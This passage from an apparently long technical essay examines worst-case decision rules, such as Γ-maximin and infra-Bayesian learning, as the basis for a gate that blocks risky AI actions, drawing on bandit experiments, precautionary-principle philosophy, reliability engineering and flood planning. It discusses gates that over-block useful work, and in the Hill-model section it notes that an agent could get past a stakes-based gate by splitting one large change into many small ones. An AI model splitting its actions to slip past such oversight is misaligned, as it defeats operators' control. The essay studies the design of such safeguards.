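| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

A second type of Bayesian agent, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from its posterior, did almost as badly with the wrong prior. Its median regret was 595.2.

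The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the losses from a badly wrong prior without needing a good one, but when the world is almost certainly safe, it gives up nearly all the benefit of the better-paying arm. Pulling that arm gains 0.4 per round in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so an agent that knows which arm pays more should avoid it only if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The infra-Bayesian agent behaves like a Bayesian who is nearly certain of risk, because its credal set allows any probability of a risky world. If the set had capped that probability at 3%, the agent would have favoured the better-paying arm.

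The agent handles only finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and problems without lasting states, and its regret grows in proportion to time. The experiments show that the theory can be implemented on a computer, but they provide little evidence yet about how it would perform in a realistic task.

### Low regret and the safety of a single action

The learners with √T regret assume the worst within each hypothesis, but they choose between hypotheses optimistically, acting on the one with the highest guarantee among those that still fit the evidence. In the file example, they try method A first. The next table compares this with two other ways of treating the hypotheses, assuming that A has the lowest chance of success that the true hypothesis allows.

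| Treatment of the two hypotheses | Value given to A | First choice | Regret over 1,000 nights if hypothesis 1 is true | Regret if hypothesis 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the higher guarantee | 0.7 | A | about 0 | 20 |
| Average them equally | 0.4 | B | 200 | 0 |
| Take the lower guarantee | 0.1 | B | 200 | 0 |

Agents in the last two rows use B every night and so never learn about A. If hypothesis 1 is true, their regret grows by 0.2 a night. Optimism prevents this, because an optimistic agent either gets the reward it predicted or finds out that it was wrong.

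For a gate, the harm done while learning may be unacceptable. If hypothesis 2 is true, the first use of method A fails with probability 0.9, and the 50 test nights include about 45 failures. B would have failed on about 25 of those nights, so testing A adds only about 20 to the regret, which is negligible over a million nights. But if a failure destroyed the files permanently, a failure on the first night would leave nothing to move on the second. The bandit model excludes this possibility because the same arms are available in every round.

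Kosoy and Pathak's fast learner is a clear example of this optimism. It scores an arm by its lowest reward over all outcomes, but first adds a bonus to each outcome unlike those it has seen, so a terrible outcome that has never occurred may hardly lower the score. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead assumes the worst about anything new. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler learner plays each arm for a fixed block of rounds. The proof allows the maximum possible loss throughout any block that teaches the learner something new, but the bound on total loss stays low because there are few such blocks.

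A gate needs a rule that calculates an action's lowest expected utility under each surviving hypothesis, then takes the lowest of those figures. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail already takes the worst case across theories, though each of their theories is a single distribution rather than a set of distributions.

Part of Appel and Kosoy's method could support a gate that blocks actions by their worst-case expected utility. Their learner drops a hypothesis only when its accumulated conflict with the market's predictions passes a limit. If the list of hypotheses is finite, a true hypothesis survives with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. This holds however the agent picks its actions, so the gate can use it without being optimistic. If a true hypothesis survives, the lowest expected utility across the surviving hypotheses cannot exceed the action's real expected utility.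 The guarantee would then require only a true partial description of the world rather than an exact theory.

Such a gate has the drawback given in the last row of the table. Like the level-α guardrail with a small α, it could block an untried action forever. In the trap problem, even 100 harmless pulls of the higher-reward arm would be weak evidence of safety, since a risky world produces such a run 37% of the time. Exploration therefore has to happen where failure does little damage, such as on a copy of the database. An optimistic learner is well suited to choosing those tests, as long as the pessimistic gate controls which actions reach the live system.

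## When worst-case caution is justified in safety-critical decisions

A pessimistic gate can block a useful action indefinitely, so its designer needs a specific reason to assume the worst. The usual reasons are that an adversary may choose the circumstances, that losses are irreversible, that people with different priors must accept the decision, and that evidence about rare disasters is thin. Each depends on premises that hold for only some decisions. The test case is again the database change, worth +10 if harmless and −100 if harmful. Its probability of harm is between 0.01 and 0.15, so its lowest expected utility is −6.5.

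### Adversaries

Γ-maximin is the right rule when an opponent wants the operator to do as badly as possible and can bring about any distribution in the credal set but none outside it. The expected utility the operator should assign to each action is then its lowest value over that set.

The premise about motives often fails. For example, a thief who wants to copy a database has no interest in corrupting it. The premise about powers fails whenever the set of probabilities comes from test statistics. An upper limit of 0.15 on the probability of harm, based on a hundred test runs, allows for sampling error, but an attacker who can insert code into the change could make harm certain.

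A cautious gate also gives some opponents a new way to attack. If someone files a false fault report that raises the upper probability of harm from 0.05 to 0.15, the lowest expected utility falls from 4.5 to −6.5 and the gate blocks the change. An attacker could use this to delay a security patch. So the argument supports Γ-maximin only if the designer bases the set of probabilities on what the opponent can actually do and controls who can widen it.

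### Irreversible losses and Gardiner's conditions

The argument from irreversibility says that a lost benefit can be recovered later and a catastrophe can't. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, made this more exact by stating when maximin over outcomes is a reasonable form of precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives four conditions:

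1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The encyclopedia shows why maximin needs such limits with a choice between two options. The first is worth 7 in a good scenario and 6 in a bad one, and the second is worth 15 and 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Γ-maximin picks the second unless the credal set includes a probability above 8/9 for the bad scenario.

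A well-built credal set therefore largely covers conditions 1 and 4, since its width reflects how insecure the estimates are and it leaves out far-fetched distributions. But Γ-maximin has no counterpart to conditions 2 and 3. If a backup can restore the data, the database change has no unacceptable outcome, but the rule still blocks it. By contrast, deleting a hospital's only copy of its records to free some disk space easily meets both conditions.

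*There is no core to precaution* disputes that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions about precaution, and doubts that any single decision rule could. It instead offers a handful of precautionary practices from navigation. This objection seems a fair reason not to treat the four conditions as a definition, though they remain a useful checklist.

Irreversibility also supports caution without any credal set. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision maker can expect to learn more, reversible options have extra value, known as quasi-option value. Suppose the probability of harm is exactly 0.08 and a conclusive test for whether the change is harmful lowers utility by 2. Making the change now has an expected utility of 1.2, while testing first has an expected utility of 0.92 × 10 − 2 = 7.2, so an ordinary expected-utility maximiser tests first.

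The same reasoning can favour acting early. In an example from Chisholm and Clarke, cited in the encyclopedia, greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, so delaying emissions cuts also closes off options.

### People with different priors

A decision often affects people who disagree about the probabilities, and the operator may owe all of them a justification. Γ-maximin guarantees that nobody whose prior is in the credal set expects less than the action's lowest expected utility.

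But people also compare a decision with its alternative. A reviewer who puts the probability of harm at 0.01 expects to lose 8.9 if the gate blocks the database change, and one who puts it at 0.15 expects to lose 6.5 if the gate allows it. Both have a complaint, and the first reviewer's is larger. To favour the second, the operator needs the further premise that doing harm is worse than withholding a benefit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version for governments, whose obligation not to harm the population overrides a weaker obligation to do good. The premise is plausible when the operator gets the benefit and outsiders bear the harm, but much less plausible when the same people would receive both.

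Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, defends a related principle. When we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should give bad outcomes as much weight as a reasonable person could. This principle supports caution on other people's behalf even when everyone agrees on the probabilities.

### Rare failures and thin evidence

The argument from thin evidence seems the strongest of the four. To show with 95% confidence that a car has at most one fatal crash per 100 million miles, testers need about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) notes that testing for such small failure rates is often infeasible. An assessor who uses a single prior must then invent its details, and the result may depend on them.

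Reliability engineers can apply worst-case caution through conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, for example 90% confidence that the probability of a catastrophic failure on each run is no more than 0.001. The credal set contains every prior that fits this statement. The assessor then updates each prior on the test record and reports the worst result.

The worst prior here puts 0.9 of its weight on a failure probability of exactly 0.001 and the remaining 0.1 on a single higher value, chosen to be as damaging as possible without making the clean test record too unlikely.

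| Runs without failure | Worst-case expected probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.0047 |
| 100 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |

The first hundred clean runs greatly lower the worst-case figure, but no number of runs brings it below 0.001, because the assessor's statement allows for a failure probability of exactly 0.001. A prior that spread the 90% evenly between 0 and 0.001 would give about 0.00001 after 100,000 clean runs. That is a hundred times lower, but only because the prior adds an assumption that the assessor never made.

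To get below 0.001, the assessor must also defend, for example, a probability that the software has no faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes uses of the method for such claims. It also cites work on when road testing cannot demonstrate the desired reliability of self-driving cars.

The worst-case prior depends on the quantity being estimated. After 100 clean runs, the prior that gives the highest expected probability of failure has its upper point at about 0.011. For the chance that the next 1,000 runs all succeed, the worst-case upper point is about 0.0035, which gives a chance of 0.341. Reusing the first prior would give 0.354. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, warns that such errors are always unjustifiably optimistic. Salako (2025),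 in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives the worst case for future operation directly. A gate should likewise recalculate the worst case for each decision instead of reusing one pessimistic distribution.

### A worst case for sea level

Flood planners face a similar problem. As Bradley points out in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, they must design defences before they know how floods will be distributed in future. In *Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise*, Buchanan, Kopp and colleagues (2015) calculated how much extra height keeps the expected number of floods at its historical level. They give an expert distribution of sea-level rise a weight β, which represents the planner's confidence in it, and give the remaining 1 − β to a worst case, the distribution's 99.9th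 percentile. If sea level cannot rise by more than this worst case, their method amounts to taking the upper expected number of floods over an ε-contamination set with ε = 1 − β.

A Boston homeowner who has full confidence in a single probability distribution for sea-level rise needs 0.3 metres of extra height to keep the average annual flood risk at 1% from 2020 to 2050. Across the American tide gauges in the study, the height needed to keep the risk at 1% in a given year exceeds the expected rise by an average of 4 cm in 2050 and 60 cm in 2100. These margins arise without any ambiguity about the probabilities, because an unexpectedly high sea adds more floods than an unexpectedly low one prevents.

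Doubt about the distribution can add much more. Buchanan and colleagues cite an estimate that a sea-level rise of about 0.5 metres would make a flood with a 0.1% annual chance at London's Thames Barrier ten times as likely. Suppose that every 0.5 metres of rise multiplies the chance by ten and that the experts predict a rise of exactly 0.5 metres.

| Confidence in the prediction | Worst-case rise | Extra height needed |
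|---|---|---|
| 100% | not used | 0.50 m |
| 99% | 1.5 m | 0.65 m |
| 90% | 1.5 m | 1.02 m |
| 90% | 2.0 m | 1.50 m |

At 90% confidence, raising the worst case by half a metre adds almost half a metre to the wall. PreventionWeb reports a larger revision for the Thames Estuary, where new research cut the estimated worst-case increase in maximum water levels this century from 4.2 to 2.7 metres, which weakened the case for a barrage to keep out the tide. The worst case also depends on the time horizon. *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* gives high-end projections that exceed 1 metre by 2100 and 4 metres by 2150.

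London's planners kept several flood defence options open instead of settling on one worst case. The Thames Barrier's designers meant it to last until 2030 and withstand a one-in-1,000-year event. According to Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise*, planners used several possible pathways for the rest of the century because building has high irreversible costs. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) explains that they can switch pathways or move deadlines when projections change. The worst case then determines which options planners keep open, but they don't have to pay for all of them now. A gate that blocks AI actions can similarly allow a risky change in stages that the operator can undo.

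### A steep loss instead of a credal set

Some critics think a separate precautionary rule is unnecessary because expected utility already gives large harms more weight. If the harm from the database change is a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, a probability of exactly 0.08 gives an expected value of 9.2 − 80 = −70.8, so an expected-utility maximiser blocks the change. It would do the same for a loss of only 116. Prins, van der Ploeg and van den Bremer (2025) take this general approach to flood defences in *Sea Level Rise and Optimal Flood Protection under Uncertainty*, deriving the best level of protection from uncertainty, costs and preferences that include risk aversion.

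If 1,000 accurately measures the harm, every rule should use it. Many disputes that appear to be about ambiguity may actually be about how bad the harm is, and a designer should settle those first.

However, a gate with a steep loss and a single prior still makes the same decision whether a probability of 0.08 was measured or guessed. If testing narrowed the range from 0.01–0.15 to 0.07–0.09, the lowest expected utility at the original loss of 100 would rise to 0.1, and Γ-maximin would allow the change. A gate that used 0.08 and a loss of 116 would still block it.

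Inflating the loss to express doubt also distorts other decisions. Cutting a well-measured probability of harm from 0.08 to 0.03 is worth 5.5 when the loss is 100, but would appear to be worth 50.5 if someone had raised the loss to 1,000.

The quality of the evidence still matters when a large loss is stated accurately. Suppose a change gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 1,000 if it fails. Its expected utility is positive only if the probability of failure is below about 0.0099. An estimate of 0.005 gives an expected utility of 4.95, but if the evidence is consistent with any probability from 0.001 to 0.02, the lowest expected utility is −10.2. As the possible loss grows, the decision depends on smaller probabilities, which are the hardest to measure.

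One subtler way to be cautious with a single probability, which Weirich suggests, is to count the risk itself as part of each outcome. A bet on poor evidence then has lower utility whether it wins or loses. At a guessed probability of 0.08, deducting more than 1.2 from each outcome's utility would block the database change. This method distinguishes good evidence from bad, but the designer still needs some way to set the deduction.

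Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility changes the weights instead. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that much. If the function squares the probability, the database change is worth −100 + 0.92² × 110 = −6.9, even though the probability of harm is known to be 0.08. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this foundation, risk avoidance, from ambiguity aversion.

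The difference between a known and an unknown probability of harm shows when a decision repeats. Over 10,000 independent changes with a known 0.08 probability of harm, the expected total gain is 12,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,000. A loss is very unlikely, so even a cautious operator can accept the whole series. If the probability is unknown but the same for every change, repetition does not remove the risk of a large loss, because at 0.15 the expected total is −65,000. A credal set represents this shared uncertainty.

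### Four criticisms

Critics complain that the least plausible distribution in the set determines the decision. Gärdenfors and Sahlin's reliability threshold removes absurd distributions, but one just above the threshold still has total influence. Weirich points out that their procedure lets the decision maker choose the threshold but not how cautiously to act once it is set.

Another objection is that a wide set of probability distributions leads to paralysis, as it nearly did for the most cautious guardrail in the bandit experiment. Γ-maximin always selects an option; the paralysis comes from treating inaction as a safe default. *Better difference-making views* raises this objection to a related kind of caution, which judges an act by the difference it makes to the status quo. Since almost any act could backfire, such caution may lead to general inaction.

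A worst-case rule should count what happens if nobody acts, because blocking an action can also cause harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Sven Ove Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might be useless, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The lake's death is valued at −12 and the harm to animals at −5, so the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17. Maximin over outcomes therefore leaves the lake alone, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice. Γ-maximin adds the chemical if the evidence shows only that the probability of it saving the lake is above 5/12. A gate that always values blocking at 0 would still block the chemical, because every outcome of adding it has a negative value.

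Some historical evidence suggests that excessive precaution is a less common mistake than delay. According to the encyclopedia, Daniel Steel examined alleged cases of excessive precaution and found that most involved no regulation, or mild and easily reversed measures such as a warning label on saccharin. Delays in responding to real threats had often done serious and lasting harm. But these were slow public decisions in which influential parties gained from delay. An automatic gate can refuse thousands of useful actions a day, so its designer has to measure the losses from blocking instead of assuming they are small.

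The last complaint is that Γ-maximin doesn't separate how much someone doubts the probabilities from how much they dislike that doubt. If an operator widens the probability range from 0.01–0.09 to 0.01–0.15, an auditor can't tell from the new range whether the operator found evidence of danger or became more anxious.

### Graded alternatives

Several models replace the all-or-nothing set with something more gradual. Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005. It gives each distribution a weight, calculates the action's expected utility under each, and averages the results after applying a curved function φ:

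V = sum over distributions P of [weight of P × φ(expected utility under P)].

The weights represent the designer's doubt about which probability is right, and a more sharply curved φ means a stronger dislike of that doubt. Suppose 0.01 and 0.15 have equal weight, so that the expected utility of the database change is either 8.9 or −6.5. With φ(x) = −e^(−ax), a larger a means more dislike. At a = 0.02, the change is worth the same as a guaranteed utility of 0.6, and the gate allows it. At a = 0.1, it is worth −1.5, and the gate blocks it. As a grows without limit, the value approaches −6.5, the Γ-maximin figure. But if the designer gives 0.15 a weight of only 10%, the value at a = 0.1 is 5.8, so an implausible distribution no longer determines the decision by itself.

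Variational preferences, due to Fabio Maccheroni, Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini, keep the minimum but add a penalty c(P) for each distribution:

V = lowest over P of [expected utility under P + c(P)].

Less plausible distributions get a larger penalty, so they are less likely to produce the minimum. Γ-maximin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who study economic policy when the model may be wrong, use a penalty of θ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from one estimated distribution. For the database change with an estimated harm probability of 0.02, the expected utility is 7.8, while V is 2.6 at θ = 50 and −0.3 at θ = 40.

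The lowest value in Hansen and Sargent's version is −θ ln(average of e^(−u/θ)), where u is the utility and the average uses the estimated distribution. For actions whose outcomes have fixed utilities, ranking by this value is the same as ranking by expected utility with a steeper utility function, −e^(−u/θ). The rule is then equivalent to the steep-loss alternative and has the same limitation. The ranking doesn't depend on whether a probability of 0.02 was measured or guessed, unless the designer changes θ.

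Brian Hill's model uses a series of nested credal sets, each held with more confidence than the narrower ones inside it. More important decisions require more confidence, and therefore a wider set. Suppose an assessor is fairly confident that the probability of harm is between 0.07 and 0.09, and very confident that it is between 0.01 and 0.15. For a small change that gains 1 or loses 10, the gate might use the narrow range. The lowest expected utility is then 0.01, so the gate allows the change. The original, larger change has the same ratio of gain to loss, but the gate would use the wide range and block it. An agent could exploit this by splitting a large change into ten small ones, so the gate would have to judge the stakes of the whole task.

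| Model | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | one credal set |
| Smooth ambiguity | a weight for every distribution and a degree of dislike |
| Variational | a penalty for every distribution |
| Hansen and Sargent | one estimated distribution and θ |
| Hill | nested sets and a rule linking stakes to confidence |

The smooth model requires the most input, since a person who can't defend a single probability of harm may find it no easier to defend weights on many possible probabilities. Hill's model requires only a ranking by confidence, which reviewers may be able to give.

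Making caution a matter of degree doesn't solve the problem with sequences of choices. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue against all such preferences, including worst-case rules and models with second-order probabilities. Suppose someone would rather bet on a fair coin than on an unfamiliar event, and would also rather bet against the coin than against the event. They are about to learn whether the coin and the event came out the same way.

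- If they did, each coin bet pays the same as the matching bet on or against the event, and neither preference survives.
- If they didn't, a bet on the event is equivalent to a bet against the coin. Whichever side of the coin the person then likes at least as much, one of the two original preferences fails again.

So the person holds at least one preference that they know they will abandon no matter what they learn, and a trader can use this to take something from them without giving anything in return. The proof assumes that once evidence rules out a state, payoffs in that state stop mattering. The infra-Bayesian update does not make this assumption. The designer of a gate can avoid this loss by fixing a whole policy in advance, with the drawbacks described earlier.

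### Robustness instead of ambiguity aversion

Nehring thinks these models pursue the wrong aim. In this view, a rational person facing ambiguity seeks a robust choice, one that does justice to all the reasonable distributions and doesn't depend on an arbitrary or one-sided assumption.

In one version of Pascal's wager, there are m rival gods and the evidence favours none over another. A secular life is worth −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. Following a particular faith is worth 9 if its god exists, −11 if another does, and −1 if none does. A hopeful person may prefer each faith to a secular life but has no reason to choose one faith over another. If they pick at random and some god exists, their expected utility is −11 + 20/m, which is below −10 when there are more than 20 faiths. Random choice is then worse on average than a secular life, whether or not a god exists. Nehring concludes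 that choosing any one faith would rest on an inflated hope, so the secular life is the robust choice.

Γ-maximin also selects the secular life here, but Nehring thinks relying on the worst distribution alone is one-sided and so not robust. But he rejects the charge of paranoia, because using that distribution in a calculation doesn't mean believing it.

Nehring's rule rescales expected utility under each extreme distribution so that the best available option scores 1 and the worst admissible one scores 0. It then selects the option, or mixture of options, whose lowest score is highest. For the database change, allowing scores 1 at a harm probability of 0.01 and 0 at 0.15, while blocking scores 0 and 1. The rule therefore recommends deciding by a fair coin toss. Nehring accepts such coin tosses but suspects the rule is too simple, and a gate that let through half of these changes at random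 would be hard to defend.

A less drastic proposal in the same article suits a gate better. It prefers option f to option g if

γ × [lowest expected utility of f − lowest expected utility of g] + (1 − γ) × [lowest difference between them under any one distribution] ≥ 0.

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the formula is Γ-maximin, and at γ = 0 it is the unanimity rule. For the faulty pump, shutting down has the better worst case by 1.4 but could be worse by 1 when both options are compared under the same distribution, so shutting down ranks higher once γ reaches about 0.42. For the database change, allowing it never ranks higher, and blocking it ranks higher only if γ is at least 0.58. Below that, neither option ranks above the other, which a designer could treat as a signal to ask a person.

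### Features that favour or disfavour the rule

A designer can start by calculating the verdict with both the best single estimate and Γ-maximin, using honest utilities each time. If the verdicts agree, as they do for the database change when the range is 0.01 to 0.05, the choice of rule doesn't affect that proposal. If they disagree, these features bear on which verdict to follow.

| Feature | Favours Γ-maximin | Counts against it |
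|---|---|---|
| Evidence | supports defensible bounds but no single figure | supports a good estimate, or no useful bounds |
| Loss | permanent and unacceptable | recoverable, or comparable to the forgone gain |
| Default | safe, or with its own risks included | dangerous but counted as 0 |
| Opponent | can choose among the distributions in the set | absent, or gains from blocked actions |
| Who bears the harm | outsiders who get little of the benefit | the people who would benefit |
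| Repetition | many decisions share one unknown probability, with the same worst case | the worst case for one decision is a good case for another |

The features can conflict. When a security patch is urgent, there may be little evidence about its effects and a capable opponent to consider. Both favour caution, but the server stays exposed until the patch is installed. Γ-maximin can still be suitable, but only if the gate compares the worst case of installing the patch with the worst case of waiting.
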